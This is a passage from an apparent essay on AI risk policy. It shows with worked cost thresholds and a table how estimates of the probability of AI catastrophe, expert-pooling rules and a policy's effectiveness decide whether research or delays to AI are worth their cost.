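Whether any of this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk of a disaster with harm H. It is worth its cost if p × f × H is greater than C, so the probability has to exceed

p* = C/(f × H).

For illustration, count only the eight billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, so that H is $8,000 trillion. Consider three policies that would each remove a tenth of the risk:

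| Cost of the policy | Threshold p* | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.025% | yes | yes |
| $30 trillion | 3.75% | no | yes |
| $100 trillion | 12.5% | no | no |

The first policy could be a large research programme and the other two long delays to AI. The losses from a delay would include any lives that AI would have saved in the meantime. People who put the risk at 1% and at 10% would agree about the first and third policies, because their dispute matters only for policies with a threshold between their two figures. Someone who accepts LeCun's old figure of less than 0.01% would reject even the research programme.

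The choice of pooling rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. The mean of the five experts' answers, 23.2%, would justify all three policies, while the median and the geometric mean of odds would justify only the first two. Without the expert who answered 90%, the mean would justify only the first two policies, and the other two rules would justify only the research.

The threshold is just as sensitive to f. If the $30 trillion delay would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 37.5%, which is above both 1% and 10%. If the delay would remove half the risk, the threshold falls to 0.75%, which is below both. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, in which case f is negative and no p(doom) could justify the policy on these grounds. An official deciding between 1% and 10% may therefore learn more by asking how well the policy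 would work.

The same table shows how much the listener's choice of weight matters. Hearing the expert who gives 20% raised his probability from 1% to 2.6%, which changes none of the three decisions. He would have to give her a weight of more than 0.42 to support the $30 trillion delay.
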